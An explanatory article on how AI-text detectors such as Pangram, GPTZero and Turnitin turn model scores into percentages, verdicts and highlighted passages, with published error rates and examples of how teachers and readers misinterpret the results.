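# How AI detectors display confidence: scores, verdicts and highlighted text, and how users misread them

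## What an AI detector computes and what it shows

An AI detector is a program that estimates whether a person or an AI system made a text, image or recording. Text detectors spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and fluent AI writing became easy to produce. By 2024, two thirds of American teachers used these detectors regularly, according to a survey cited in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The commercial text detectors that researchers test most often are Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai.

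A detector is a classifier, software that sorts each input into one of a few categories, as a spam filter does with email. The makers of most commercial detectors collect many texts by people and many by language models (the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals), then adjust a neural network until its output separates the two groups. Some free tools work differently. Binoculars, an open-source detector, uses a pair of language models to measure how predictable a text's wording is, because AI text tends to be more predictable than human text.

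### One essay, from text to verdict

Suppose a student hands in a 400-word essay and the teacher pastes it into Pangram. Version 3.3, from May 2026, is a convenient example because its makers published the cut-offs. The detector splits the essay into tokens (words and pieces of words) and passes them through its network. It scores long documents in separate stretches called windows, but this essay is short enough to score whole. The network produces a score from 0 to 1 (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026, *Pangram 3.3*). Say the essay gets 0.81.

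The detector turns its score into a verdict, the label the teacher sees, by comparing the score with thresholds that people at the company chose. Pangram 3.3 has three. It labels a text "Human" for a score up to 0.25, "Lightly AI-assisted" from there to 0.5, "Moderately AI-assisted" from 0.5 to 0.75, and "AI" at 0.75 or more. A score of 0.81 gives the verdict "AI", but a few changed sentences might have lowered it to 0.74, which would give "Moderately AI-assisted".

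The same score can also produce different verdicts on free and paid accounts. When Pangram introduced the two in-between labels with version 3.0, it turned them off by default for free accounts, which showed lightly assisted text as human and moderately assisted text as AI-generated.

GPTZero uses a different rule, which Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) describe in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. It estimates the probabilities that a document is AI-written, mixed or human, then reports the most likely category with a confidence rating. An essay at 45% AI, 35% mixed and 20% human would therefore get the same verdict as one at 98% AI, and only the confidence rating would hint at the difference. With some detectors, a lower score points to AI. Binoculars flags a text when its score falls below a cut-off, which *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing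 Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gives as 0.85, so a reader who doesn't know the rule can learn very little from the raw score.

### Two kinds of error, and the threshold between them

A detector can flag a person's writing as AI, or it can pass AI writing as human. The false positive rate is the proportion of human-made items that the detector flags, and the false negative rate is the proportion of AI-made items that it misses. In symbols, with *s* for the score and *τ* for the threshold:

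- false positive rate = Pr(*s* ≥ *τ*, given that a person wrote the text)
- false negative rate = Pr(*s* < *τ*, given that AI wrote the text)

Both definitions describe what the detector does when the true author is known, but a teacher has the detector's result and wants to know the author, which requires a different quantity.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, took 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020 and had several language models each write a matching set. These are Pangram's results against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at a very low threshold of 0.1, with counts calculated from the published rates.

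| | Flagged as AI | Passed as human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 2 | 1,990 | 1,992 |
| Written by GPT-4.1 | 1,983 | 9 | 1,992 |

The false positive rate is 2 out of 1,992, or 0.1%. The false negative rate is 9 out of 1,992, about 0.45%.

If the threshold is raised to 0.5, the detector flags a passage only on stronger evidence. The two wrongly flagged people are no longer flagged, but the number of missed AI passages rises from 9 to 26. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increases misses to 32 with no benefit, since there were no false positives left to remove. Raising the threshold can never increase false positives or reduce misses.

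How much the threshold matters depends on how well the scores separate. GPTZero's false positive rate in the same study sat at 0.71% for every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which happens when nearly all the scores lie close to 0 or 1 and the cut-off slides through empty space. Originality.ai was at the other extreme. At a threshold of 0.5 it missed 37% of the passages by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. When Jabarian and Imas instead picked the best threshold for each genre, it missed at most 4.4% in any of them and flagged no more than 2.2% of the human passages. The detector and the passages were the same both times. (The fitted figures flatter every tool, because the fitting used the test passages themselves, and a buyer has no such luxury.)

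Whether a detector should be set to make fewer false positives or fewer false negatives depends on how much harm each does. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, then set each detector's threshold to stay within that limit, and only then compare how much AI text gets through. Pangram was the only tool in their test that could meet a limit of 0.5% without losing much of its ability to catch AI text. In practice, the detector's maker has usually chosen the balance already. Pangram tuned version 3.1 so that a false positive was five times less likely than a false negative. That is a sensible choice for a school, but perhaps the wrong one for a website trying to remove AI-written spam.

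### What appears on the screen, and who sees it

Consumer detectors show their results through four elements, though not every product uses all of them:

- a percentage, which may state how much of the document the detector labels as AI or how strongly it favours one label for the whole document
- a verdict, such as AI, Mixed or Human
- a confidence word, such as "high"
- coloured highlights over parts of the text

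*Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026) reproduces a Pangram report that shows most of these on one screen. For a 12,234-word PDF, the report gives the verdict "Mixed", a gauge reading of 61.3% AI content, and line-by-line highlighting. Pangram's programming interface, which other software uses to request results, also returns a confidence rating of High, Medium or Low.

Teachers are the most familiar users of AI detectors, but editors and conference organisers now use them too. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports that the AI conference NeurIPS ran every submission to its 2026 position-paper track through Pangram and rejected 178 of them, 18.4% of the total, without review. The journal PNAS Nexus lists Pangram among its tools for assessing submissions. Readers can check a web page through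 the right-click menu in Pangram's browser extension, and the Columbia Journalism Review describes the company's partnership with the newsletter platform Substack and its deal with NewsGuard, which rates news outlets.

Writers accused of using AI tend to be the last to see the detector's result. In July 2026 a reader told the essayist Freddie deBoer that Pangram had rated a section of one of his old posts 100% AI with high confidence. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) says that AI had no part in the post. He ran the section through Pangram himself and got the same result.

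### How accurate detectors are now

AI detectors got their poor reputation when they performed poorly. A much-cited 2023 paper tested 14 detectors and found them "neither accurate nor reliable", according to Indicator, a publication that has run its own test of Pangram. The paper did not test Pangram. Its finding is out of date for the best products but still fairly accurate for some that remain free to download.

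Jabarian and Imas, of the University of Chicago, declare no conflict of interest. They drew their human passages from six genres: news, blogs, product reviews, restaurant reviews, novels and résumés. Four language models wrote the AI passages. They tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open-source classifier based on RoBERTa and trained on output from GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The results below use a threshold of 0.5 for every detector.

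| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa missed few AI passages only because it flagged nearly everything. Even with thresholds fitted to each genre, it wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages. On human writing, the tools thus ranged from flagging none of the passages to flagging almost all of them. The commercial tools also diverged when Jabarian and Imas ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to evade detection. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres.

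That study dates from 2025, and newer models have been released since. The research organisation Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026 on text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also tested them on 495 human passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 published authors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Epoch AI prompted each model in two ways, collecting 297 passages in total with each method. When the prompt was a plain request of a few words, Pangram missed none, GPTZero two and Originality.ai one. When the model first read five real passages by a particular author and then wrote something new in that author's style, Pangram missed 30 (10%), GPTZero 32 (11%) and Originality.ai 53 (18%).

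Scientific writing accounted for most of these misses. Pangram passed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Gemini. Epoch AI counted a "Mixed" verdict as a miss because AI had written the whole passage; counting it as a catch would lower Pangram's overall miss rate to 6%. Either way, giving a chatbot samples of one's own prose offers a real chance of avoiding detection, which a one-line request for an essay does not.

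Pangram released version 4 of its detector in July 2026. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports that, by the company's own measurements, version 4 catches 99.66% of AI text and wrongly flags 0.0041% of human text, about one document in 24,000. Kharisma reports that the second figure comes from a test on one million samples of English web text, which implies about 41 false flags. Both figures are for English, and the miss rate for Urdu was 5.3%. Pangram 4 does not score texts under 50 words.

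A detector maker's figures on its own test data need an outside check, and Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) provide a good one in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. To measure how often detectors wrongly flag ordinary web pages, they drew 20,100 pages at random from archive snapshots taken before January 2022, when almost nothing on the web came from a language model. Almost any flag would therefore be a mistake. Pangram 4 flagged two pages, compared with about one expected from the company's published rate. The result is consistent with that rate, but two errors are far too few to estimate such a small rate precisely.

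On those same 20,100 pages, an open-source model from the same company flagged 1,593, or roughly one in thirteen. Visokay and colleagues had set its threshold to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark collection. On web pages from the snapshots, it flagged 4.5% of those in English only and 28.5% of the bilingual ones, possibly because it was reacting to site templates rather than the prose. So detectors from the same company can give different results, and an error rate measured on one sample may not hold for another.

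The newest figures come from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author who works at Pangram. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 English documents written by people and caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon, prompted only to say who wrote the text, also caught 97% and flagged one human document.

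A detector that is accurate on current models can miss text from a newer one. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 language models rewrite scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. Pangram 3.3.2 wrongly flagged one of the 5,000 human originals but missed most of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model released after that version of the detector. Four open-source detectors missed more than two thirds of the rewrites by each of the 23 models. Across all these tests, the best detectors almost never flag human writing, but how often they miss AI text varies widely with the model and how the text was generated.

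### Accuracy over many texts, and one result

An error rate describes how often a detector is wrong over a collection of texts. A teacher can't judge from it alone how certain to be about the result for one essay, because that also depends on factors outside the detector, such as the base rate (the proportion of AI-generated texts among everything the teacher checks).

It also matters whether the text resembles the collection. For Pangram 3.3, the company's own figures, reported by Masrour and colleagues, give a false positive rate of 0.02% on English academic writing and 0.49% on poetry. A flagged poem and a flagged term paper get the same verdict on the screen, but the detector wrongly flags people's poems about 24 times as often as their academic writing. An overall rate averages over such differences. Visokay and colleagues write that any given flag supports "a much narrower claim than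 latent authorship", where "latent authorship" means the hidden fact of who wrote the text.

After reproducing the accusation, deBoer bought a Pangram licence and submitted the whole essay, about 5,000 words, including the 300 or so that had been rated 100% AI. Pangram rated the essay 100% human, again with high confidence. Pangram's documentation for version 4, which Kharisma quotes, says that a passage will occasionally get a different prediction on its own than it does within a longer text. The two results for deBoer's 300 words cannot both be right, and even a very low false positive rate does not show which one is wrong.

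## What the percentage and the verdict measure

Pangram's "100% AI" result for deBoer's 300 words meant that it had labelled the whole passage as AI. Its confidence appeared separately, in a short note underneath. deBoer found that many people took "100% AI" to mean "we are 100% sure". That is one writer's impression from many online arguments, but Kharisma quotes a professor with 25 years of experience teaching composition who seems to have read the result the same way, complaining that Pangram had called their writing AI-generated "with a 100% degree level of certainty".

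The professor's interpretation would have been roughly right for GPTZero. Its percentage is a class probability, which measures how strongly the detector favours one label for the whole document. Both products print a number from 0 to 100 next to the word "AI", so a teacher who applies one product's rule to the other will misread the score.

### Three ways to arrive at "80% AI"

Turnitin sells plagiarism checking to schools and universities, and its AI indicator sits inside the plagiarism report. It shows an AI share. Turnitin changed the method for English papers in October 2026. Its model now gives every sentence a score between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding text into account, and labels a sentence AI if the score is over a threshold. The percentage is then

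AI share = 100 × (sentences labelled AI) ÷ (sentences evaluated).

A result of 80% means that four out of five evaluated sentences scored above the threshold. The teacher can't tell from it how far above they scored. An essay with 50 evaluated sentences would show 80% whether 40 of them scored 0.99 or only just cleared the threshold.

Turnitin's percentage covers only the text its model evaluates. The model discards whatever it predicts is not a proper sentence, including lists, headers, references, tables, formulas and code, so a lab report with one AI-written page of prose and three pages of tables could show 100%. Turnitin also accepts missing some AI text in order to make fewer false accusations, and warns that a document showing 50% could contain as much as 65% AI writing.

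Older explanations of Turnitin's percentage describe it as an average of scores rather than a share of the text. In Turnitin (2023), the company said it cut a paper into overlapping segments, scored the sentences, and averaged the segment scores to estimate how much of the text was AI-generated. UW-Superior's *How to Use and Interpret Turnitin AI Writing Detection*, a university help page, also describes an average, and tells instructors that 50% does not mean exactly half the text. The two measures can differ greatly. If all 50 sentences of an essay score 0.4, the average is 40%, but the share of sentences above a threshold of 0.5 is zero. If 20 sentences score 1 and 30 score 0, both measures are 40%.

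Pangram also reports a share. Its *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) says that a score of 30% on a ten-page paper means about three pages look like AI writing. The share includes AI-assisted text (human writing that an AI tool has edited) as well as text that AI generated outright. Kharisma reproduces a Pangram 3.0 report that splits one document into 80.2% AI-generated, 15.8% AI-assisted and 4% human. By Pangram's description, that document is 96% AI, because the first two categories are added together. Most people hearing "96% AI" would probably not picture a document in which a person wrote about a sixth of the text and an AI tool then edited that part.

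According to GPTZero, "100% AI" means that its model is confident AI wrote the whole document, not that 100% of the sentences are AI. Adam's *How the Best AI Detector Provides Interpretable Scores* explains why the company splits its probability among AI, Mixed and Human. With a single AI probability, a reader could take 50% to mean that AI and a human were equally likely to have written the text, or that AI wrote half of it. With three classes, a document that is clearly half AI and half human gets a high Mixed probability (79% in Adam's example), and one that AI wrote throughout gets a high AI probability (98%).

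GPTZero's AI class covers only documents that AI wrote entirely, so a paper that is clearly half AI can have a very low AI probability. A teacher who wants to know whether the student used AI to write any of it has to add the AI and Mixed probabilities. For the essay mentioned earlier, at 45% AI, 35% Mixed and 20% Human, the total is 80%, which the screen doesn't show.

### One document through each scheme

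Suppose every detector agrees that AI wrote 20 sentences of a 50-sentence document and a person wrote the other 30. If the AI sentences have 30 words each and the human ones have 15, AI wrote 40% of the sentences but 57% of the words (600 of 1,050). Pangram 4 measures shares by characters, as Utomo (2026) reports in *Pangram 4*, citing the company's model card (the technical summary that a developer publishes with a model). If the AI and human words have the same average length, the share by characters is about the same as the share by words.

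| Scheme | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | 20 of 50 sentences | 40% |
| Turnitin, if 10 of the human lines are list items | 20 of 40 sentences | 50% |
| Pangram 4 | 600 of 1,050 words | 57% |
| GPTZero | probability of each class for the whole document | Mixed, at perhaps 79% |

The GPTZero figure comes from Adam's example because it cannot be calculated from the number of flagged sentences. It would rise if the detector's confidence that the document was mixed increased, even if the mixture stayed the same. For Mixed documents, GPTZero separately reports how many sentences are likely AI, which here would be 20.

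None of these detectors has made an error, and they agree about every sentence. Yet a department with a rule such as "investigate anything over 50%" would open a case based on Pangram's result but not Turnitin's, and the rule has no clear meaning for GPTZero. Pangram advises that scores below 20% often reflect ordinary writing software and scores above 60% often justify a conversation with the writer. Those thresholds apply to the share of a text identified as AI. A GPTZero result of 60% AI would instead mean that the detector rated full AI authorship as more likely than not, with considerable doubt.

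### Windows

In the example, every sentence came with a correct label, but a detector can't determine that label from the sentence alone. A person or an AI could have written "The results were consistent with earlier studies." Detectors therefore score sentences in context, one window of text at a time. In Turnitin's 2023 design, each window was a few hundred words long and overlapped with the next, so the model processed each sentence together with its neighbours.

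The method in Pangram 3.1, from January 2026, shows how much processing sits between the windows and the screen. Pangram describes these steps for any document over 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words):

1. Cut the document into overlapping windows of fixed size and score each one.
2. Find the places where the score is uncertain, or where neighbouring windows get opposite labels, and score smaller windows around them.
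3. Combine the window scores into sentence scores, then group consecutive sentences with similar scores into longer passages.
4. Merge passages with similar predictions and remove outliers.

The company still put the detector's resolution at about 75 words. Below that length, the detector could label a passage as AI-assisted but could not separate the human parts from the AI parts.

The share can change depending on where the AI text falls. Suppose a detector splits the 50-sentence document into five windows of ten sentences and gives each window one label. If the AI wrote the first 20 sentences, the detector labels two of the five windows as AI and reports the correct share, 40%. If the 20 sentences are scattered evenly, every window contains four AI sentences and six human ones, so all five will tend to get the same label and the share could be 0% or 100%.

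*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) runs each chapter of a book through Pangram 3.3 and defines the book's AI score as the percentage of windows of text with any label other than "Human Written". It classifies a book that scores above 25% as having "substantial AI text". A novel whose author had software lightly polish every page could score 100%, the same as a novel that AI wrote from start to finish. This score may be acceptable for tracking a market, but it would be a poor basis for judging one author.

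A share based on *n* equal windows can only be a multiple of 1/*n*. A short text may have only one window, in which case its share is either 0% or 100%. Turnitin warns that its predictions for papers of only a few hundred words are mostly "all or nothing", so it may flag a short text that mixes AI and human writing as entirely AI. It does not process English papers with fewer than 300 words of prose.

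Pangram 4 has finer resolution. According to Utomo, it uses overlapping windows of 512 tokens, perhaps 380 words, but predicts a label for every token inside them: Human, AI-Assisted or AI-Generated. Where windows overlap, it averages the predictions. Then it chooses the most likely sequence of labels for the whole document with a conditional random field, a statistical model in which each label depends partly on the labels beside it. In general form, a model like this gives every possible sequence of labels *y* a total

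total(*y*) = Σ evidence(*yₜ*) + Σ transition(*yₜ₋₁*, *yₜ*),

where the evidence term measures how well each label fits the text at position *t*, and the transition term makes some changes of label more costly than others. The detector picks the sequence with the highest total, and finally rounds the result to whole sentences, with a minimum run of about two.

An example with invented numbers shows what the transition term does. Suppose a short passage scores 1.5 points higher as AI than as Human, the text on both sides is clearly human, and each switch between labels subtracts 1 point. Labelling the passage AI requires two switches, so the net gain is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the detector labels it Human. If a user pastes in only that passage, there are no switches, so the gain is 1.5 and the detector labels it AI.

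So the same words can get different labels depending on the text around them, without any malfunction. Utomo quotes a teacher on Reddit who saw this with one student's work. One section came back with 7.83% "possible AI use". A second section, which contained most of the first plus some new paragraphs, came back at 99.9%, and the detector now labeled paragraphs as AI that it had cleared the first time. Utomo advises scanning the whole document once instead of in pieces.

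### deBoer's tests

On 19 July 2026, when Pangram 3.3 was the current version, deBoer published a useful demonstration of these effects. Pangram labelled his 5,000-word essay human but labelled a 300-word passage from it AI. When he split the passage into smaller pieces, Pangram labelled some of them 100% human.

DeBoer then added three ChatGPT sentences, 71 words in all, to a 239-word paragraph he wrote in 2017. AI had written 23% of the combined text, but Pangram reported 100% AI with high confidence. He says that in dozens of such trials he never got a mixed result, and that he could get AI text labelled 100% human by putting it inside enough human text, or the reverse.

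A founder of Pangram replied in the comments and largely agreed with him. The founder explained that version 3.3 worked on segments of roughly 150 to 350 words and labelled a whole segment as AI if it showed strong signs of AI writing. That accounts for the 310-word test well, because the text fitted into one segment and could only score 0% or 100%, or be labelled AI-assisted as a whole. The percentage is still a share of the text, but a reader who sees "100%" can't tell that 23% was never possible.

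The founder also wrote that a result on 5,000 words "carries a lot more weight" than the same result on one paragraph. This reasoning is sound. If every 50 words of a text were twice as likely to have come from AI as from a person, and each stretch counted as independent evidence, 300 words would multiply the odds by 2⁶, or 64, and 5,000 words would multiply them by 2¹⁰⁰. Real stretches are far from independent, since a writer with a stiff style is stiff on every page, so the longer text adds much less evidence than this, though it does add some. Pangram 3.3 nevertheless displayed "100% AI" in the same way for both lengths. deBoer's complaint that a tool that accepts 50 words should either work on 50 words or display its uncertainty prominently seems fair, and the founder's reply suggests he agreed.

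Neither point settles the case that started the argument. A 300-word passage is about the size of a whole segment and four times the 75 words that Pangram gave as its resolution in January, so it was not too short to detect. More likely, the segment boundaries fell in different places once the passage was inside the essay, or the processing removed one AI-looking stretch among thousands of human words as an outlier. The extra length of the essay doesn't help much either, because deBoer's accuser claimed that AI wrote only that section. The other 4,700 words are evidence about the section only if one author wrote the whole essay, which was the point in dispute. The evidence for deBoer is his own account of writing it and how easily the label flipped.

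deBoer also spent about fifteen minutes writing a 100-word paragraph against free school lunches in a deliberately mechanical style, and Pangram labelled it 100% AI with high confidence. The founder answered that people can fool any classifier if they try, just as a gun-shaped object will set off an airport scanner. deBoer's worry is that some people write that way without trying, and he names second-language writers. There is a little evidence on that group. By the company's own scoring, which Masrour and colleagues report, Pangram 3.3 flagged none of 91 essays by non-native English writers. With a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

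Pangram 4 came out ten days after deBoer's essay. In *Pangram 4 Technical Report*, Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026) claim that it better detects the boundaries between human and AI text. It can mark passages as short as about two sentences, so in principle it could pick out deBoer's three ChatGPT sentences and report about 23%. Mixed writing remains a weakness, though. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, said that AI text with human revisions is the hardest kind to judge, according to EconoTimes' *Pangram CEO Says AI Detector Struggles With Mixed Human-AI Text* (December 2026).

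### Pangram 4's blended score

Software that requests results from Pangram also receives an AI assistance score for each segment. In version 3, this score measured how much AI had changed the text, though it is easy to mistake for a probability. Pangram illustrated the score by having ChatGPT edit one paragraph of literary criticism with three different prompts. A request to clean it up gave a score of 0.52 and the label "lightly edited", a request for more vibrant language gave 0.79 and "moderately edited", and a rewrite in the style of the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro gave 0.89 and "fully AI". Version 3.3 rescaled the score. Under its cut-offs, 0.52 means moderately assisted and 0.79 means AI, so scores saved from an older version can't be interpreted with the new cut-offs.

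Pangram 4 calculates the score from two probabilities, by a formula that both Utomo and Kharisma take from the model card:

score = P(AI-generated) + 0.5 × P(AI-assisted).

Different beliefs about a text can produce the same score.

| P(AI-generated) | P(AI-assisted) | P(human) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 + 0 = 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.60 |

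In the top row there is a 40% chance that a person wrote the text with no AI help. In the bottom row that chance is zero. An editor who bans all AI use would treat these cases very differently, but both get the same score. Scores in the middle of the scale are the most ambiguous. A score of 0.50 could mean that the detector assigns all its probability to AI-edited text, or that it splits the probability evenly between fully human and fully AI text. Adam's objection to the old 50% applies here in a new form.

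Pangram 4's score doesn't determine its label, which comes from its sequence model by a separate route. The company warns that the score is not the probability of the displayed label. *SnapJudge* (2026), which tests detectors on mathematical writing, therefore reports two results for Pangram 4. The first uses Pangram's labels and counts both AI and Mixed as AI. The second ignores the labels and sets a new cut-off on the score so that Pangram flags 0.1% of 3,000 human passages, or three of them. The score can be used this way because it ranks texts from less AI involvement to more, but a user checking a single text has nothing to rank it against.

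### From a share to a verdict

Pangram 4's verdict for a whole document comes from the shares, using two cut-offs that Utomo lists. The verdict is "Human" if at least 90% of the characters carry the human label, "AI" if at least 80% carry the AI-generated label, and "Mixed" in every other case. (Utomo also gives a document that is 85% AI as an example of Mixed, which contradicts the listed cut-offs.)

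In an essay of 10,000 characters, about 1,700 words, the verdict is "Human" if the detector labels 1,000 characters as AI, and "Mixed" if it labels one more sentence. An essay can therefore be rated "Human" with a paragraph or more of AI text, or "AI" when a person wrote a fifth of it. The lower bar for "AI" fits Spero's remark that a passage with no AI help should score 100% human, while one that AI wrote entirely may not reach 100% AI. Even a document that is the same all the way through can be "Mixed". If a person wrote every sentence and AI edited every sentence, the human and AI-generated shares are both zero.

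Pangram supplies each verdict in three lengths for other software to display. In the version 3 example response in Pangram's *Inference API*, a document that is 70% AI-generated, 20% AI-assisted and 10% human has the short verdict "Mixed" and the headline "AI Detected". A website that displayed "Mixed" would give a different impression of the same result from one that displayed "AI Detected".

People who need a yes or no have to decide whether "Mixed" counts as AI. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero and Pangram on admissions essays from before ChatGPT. Both very rarely gave those essays an "AI" verdict, but Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when "Mixed" also counted as AI use. On AI-written text, counting "Mixed" as AI reduces misses. It lowered GPTZero's miss rate from 10.8% to 8.8% when Epoch AI had models imitate particular authors. Originality.ai has no "Mixed" verdict, so it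 has to label a half-AI document as either AI or human.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) shows how a verdict's meaning can change when labels are regrouped. It grouped Pangram 2's "Possibly AI" and "Likely AI" labels as "Mixed". Those labels indicate uncertainty about who wrote an article, while "Mixed" suggests that a person and an AI each wrote part of it. The study also ran GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled human and half AI, and counted GPTZero's "Mixed" verdicts as AI.

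| | GPTZero: human | GPTZero: AI or mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: human | 490 | 10 |
| Pangram: AI | 108 | 392 |

GPTZero and Pangram agreed on 88.2% of the articles. GPTZero labelled 108 of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI as human, and these made up nearly all the disagreements. Nobody knew whether a human or an AI had written each article, so the table can't show which detector was right. The sample also excluded articles that Pangram had labelled "Mixed", on which the two detectors would probably disagree more.

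Some of that gap may come from how each product distinguishes editing from writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested both detectors on texts from 2023 to 2025, some of which AI had refined. At a cut-off of 0.5, Pangram flagged 80.1% of the refined texts and GPTZero flagged 48.5%. Moving the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered Pangram's figure from 85.1% to 79.8% and GPTZero's from 49.4% to 48.2%. Changing the cut-off within that range doesn't close the gap, because the detectors score the same texts differently. Pangram's makers have since tried to separate polishing from writing. Kharisma reports that version 4 gives a fully AI label to 0.01% of student texts polished with tools such as Grammarly, down from 0.18%. A student with a polished essay could still get a "Mixed" verdict, and a teacher would need the breakdown behind it to see that the detector had found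 editing but no generated text.

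## What the coloured highlights mean

The coloured text under a verdict means different things in different products. Turnitin and Pangram use classification highlights, which mark passages the detector has labelled as AI. GPTZero's Advanced Scan uses influence highlights, which mark sentences that pushed the result for the whole document in one direction, whether a person or AI wrote them.

In an Advanced Scan, yellow sentences push the result toward AI, green sentences push it toward human, and a darker shade means a stronger push. According to GPTZero, sentences with no colour still count but don't affect the result more than the rest of the document does, and a student who reworks every paragraph may shift the score further than one who rewrites only the coloured sentences. An earlier version, called Deep Analysis, used orange instead of yellow. GPTZero's *Understanding AI Detection Results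 with Deep Analysis* calls this and ordinary highlighting of AI-like sentences "fundamentally different concepts", though both appear on screen as sentences with a warm-coloured background.

### One paragraph, coloured twice

Suppose a student writes a paragraph about her home town and has a chatbot write the middle of it. This table gives made-up results that follow each scheme's rules.

| Sentence | Author | Classification highlight | Influence highlight |
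|---|---|---|---|
| My grandmother packed sardines at the harbour until 1987. | Student | none | dark green |
| The town had three canneries then. | Student | AI | none |
| The closures had a profound effect on the local economy. | Chatbot | AI | yellow |
| Many families moved to the city to look for work. | Chatbot | AI | none |
| Moreover, the loss of the industry weakened the town's sense of identity. | Chatbot | AI | dark yellow |
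| She still keeps her last pay slip in a biscuit tin. | Student | none | green |

A teacher looking at the classification highlights sees four coloured sentences, although the chatbot wrote three. The detector scores sentences in context, so it also coloured a sentence about the canneries that has nothing odd in it but sits next to AI text. The teacher may still ask the student to explain that sentence, as if the software had found something suspicious in it. Like Turnitin's percentage, the colour doesn't show how far above the threshold a sentence scored.

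A teacher who sees two of six sentences highlighted in yellow for influence might conclude that AI wrote a third of the paragraph, or that the student wrote the unhighlighted sentence about families moving. The highlights don't support either conclusion. The chatbot wrote that sentence, but it wasn't distinctive enough to affect the result much. The student might mistakenly expect a new verdict after rewriting the "Moreover" sentence. GPTZero says this won't always work because its model judges overall style, structure and content, and when one strongly AI-like sentence is removed, others take its place. The company also says it doesn't intend the feature for punishing students by picking out their most AI-like passages.

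A page with no highlights can also mislead. According to Turnitin's *AI writing detection model* release notes, since July 2024 a result between 1% and 19% has appeared as an asterisk, with no number or highlights, because of the risk of false positives. The detector could label nine sentences of a 50-sentence essay as AI, and the teacher would see none of them highlighted.

### Why locating AI text is harder than judging a document

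A detector has much less to go on when it colours one sentence than when it judges a whole essay. Suppose each word adds a little to the score, and slightly more on average in AI text than in human text. Over *n* words, the gap between the two averages grows in proportion to *n*, while the random variation grows only in proportion to √*n*. So

separation = (gap per word ÷ variation per word) × √*n*.

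If each word were independent evidence, the separation between AI and human scores would grow with the square root of the number of words. A 500-word essay has 25 times as many words as a 20-word sentence, so it would have five times the separation. If AI and human sentences scored 0.8 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread), a threshold halfway between them would misclassify about 34% of sentences. Essays would score 4 standard deviations apart, and a halfway threshold would misclassify about 2% of them. Words in real text aren't independent evidence, so the essay's true advantage is smaller.

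Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SenFlow*, tested sentence labelling on 16,000 documents made from biomedical abstracts and news articles. An AI model had replaced about 30% of the sentences in each, in one to three blocks. The detectors were scored by macro-F1, which combines the share of sentences given a label that should have it with the share of sentences that should have the label and get it, averaged across the human and AI labels. A perfect detector scores 1, and tossing a coin would score about 0.48 on this mix. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which were designed for whole documents, scored 0.58 and 0.67 on sentences. Luo and colleagues' own system, SenFlow, which labels all the sentences of a document together, scored 0.94.

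Labelling sentences together helps because AI text tends to come in blocks, so a sentence surrounded by AI sentences is more likely to be AI. SenFlow learned to favour keeping the same label over switching by about 2.5 to 1. AI sentences surrounded by human ones were the hardest to catch. SenFlow's accuracy fell to 0.87 on text from an AI model it hadn't trained on, and to 0.81 when it trained on abstracts and labelled news, or the reverse.

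Some of the accuracy probably came from sentence length, a cue that few teachers would think of. Sentences inserted by the model DeepSeek-V3.2 were 46–52% shorter than the human prose around them, while those inserted by the model Kimi K2 were 32–34% shorter. All four of the trained detectors that Luo and colleagues compared were better at detecting DeepSeek's sentences. A highlight can therefore be correct even when a reader can't see why from the sentence's wording.

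Finding where the author changes doesn't show who wrote the text on each side. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) tested this on Chinese texts in which AI had filled in missing sentences. One method predicted about four changes of author per text, whether the AI sentences were together (one real change) or scattered (about five). On the scattered texts it matched more of the real changes but was worse at labelling sentences as human or AI, because it assigns the labels in a separate step.

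Testing highlights also requires knowing who wrote each part of a text, which is easy when a program inserts AI sentences but harder after a person has reworked them. *LLMTrace* (Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 79,342 English and Russian texts, about 27,700 of which mix human and AI writing, with the AI parts marked down to the character. For some of these, people edited AI texts by hand, and a program compared the result with the original to mark which characters were still the AI's. This rule is consistent, but many readers would say that the person and the AI wrote a heavily reworded sentence together, and a display with one colour for AI and none for human can't show that.

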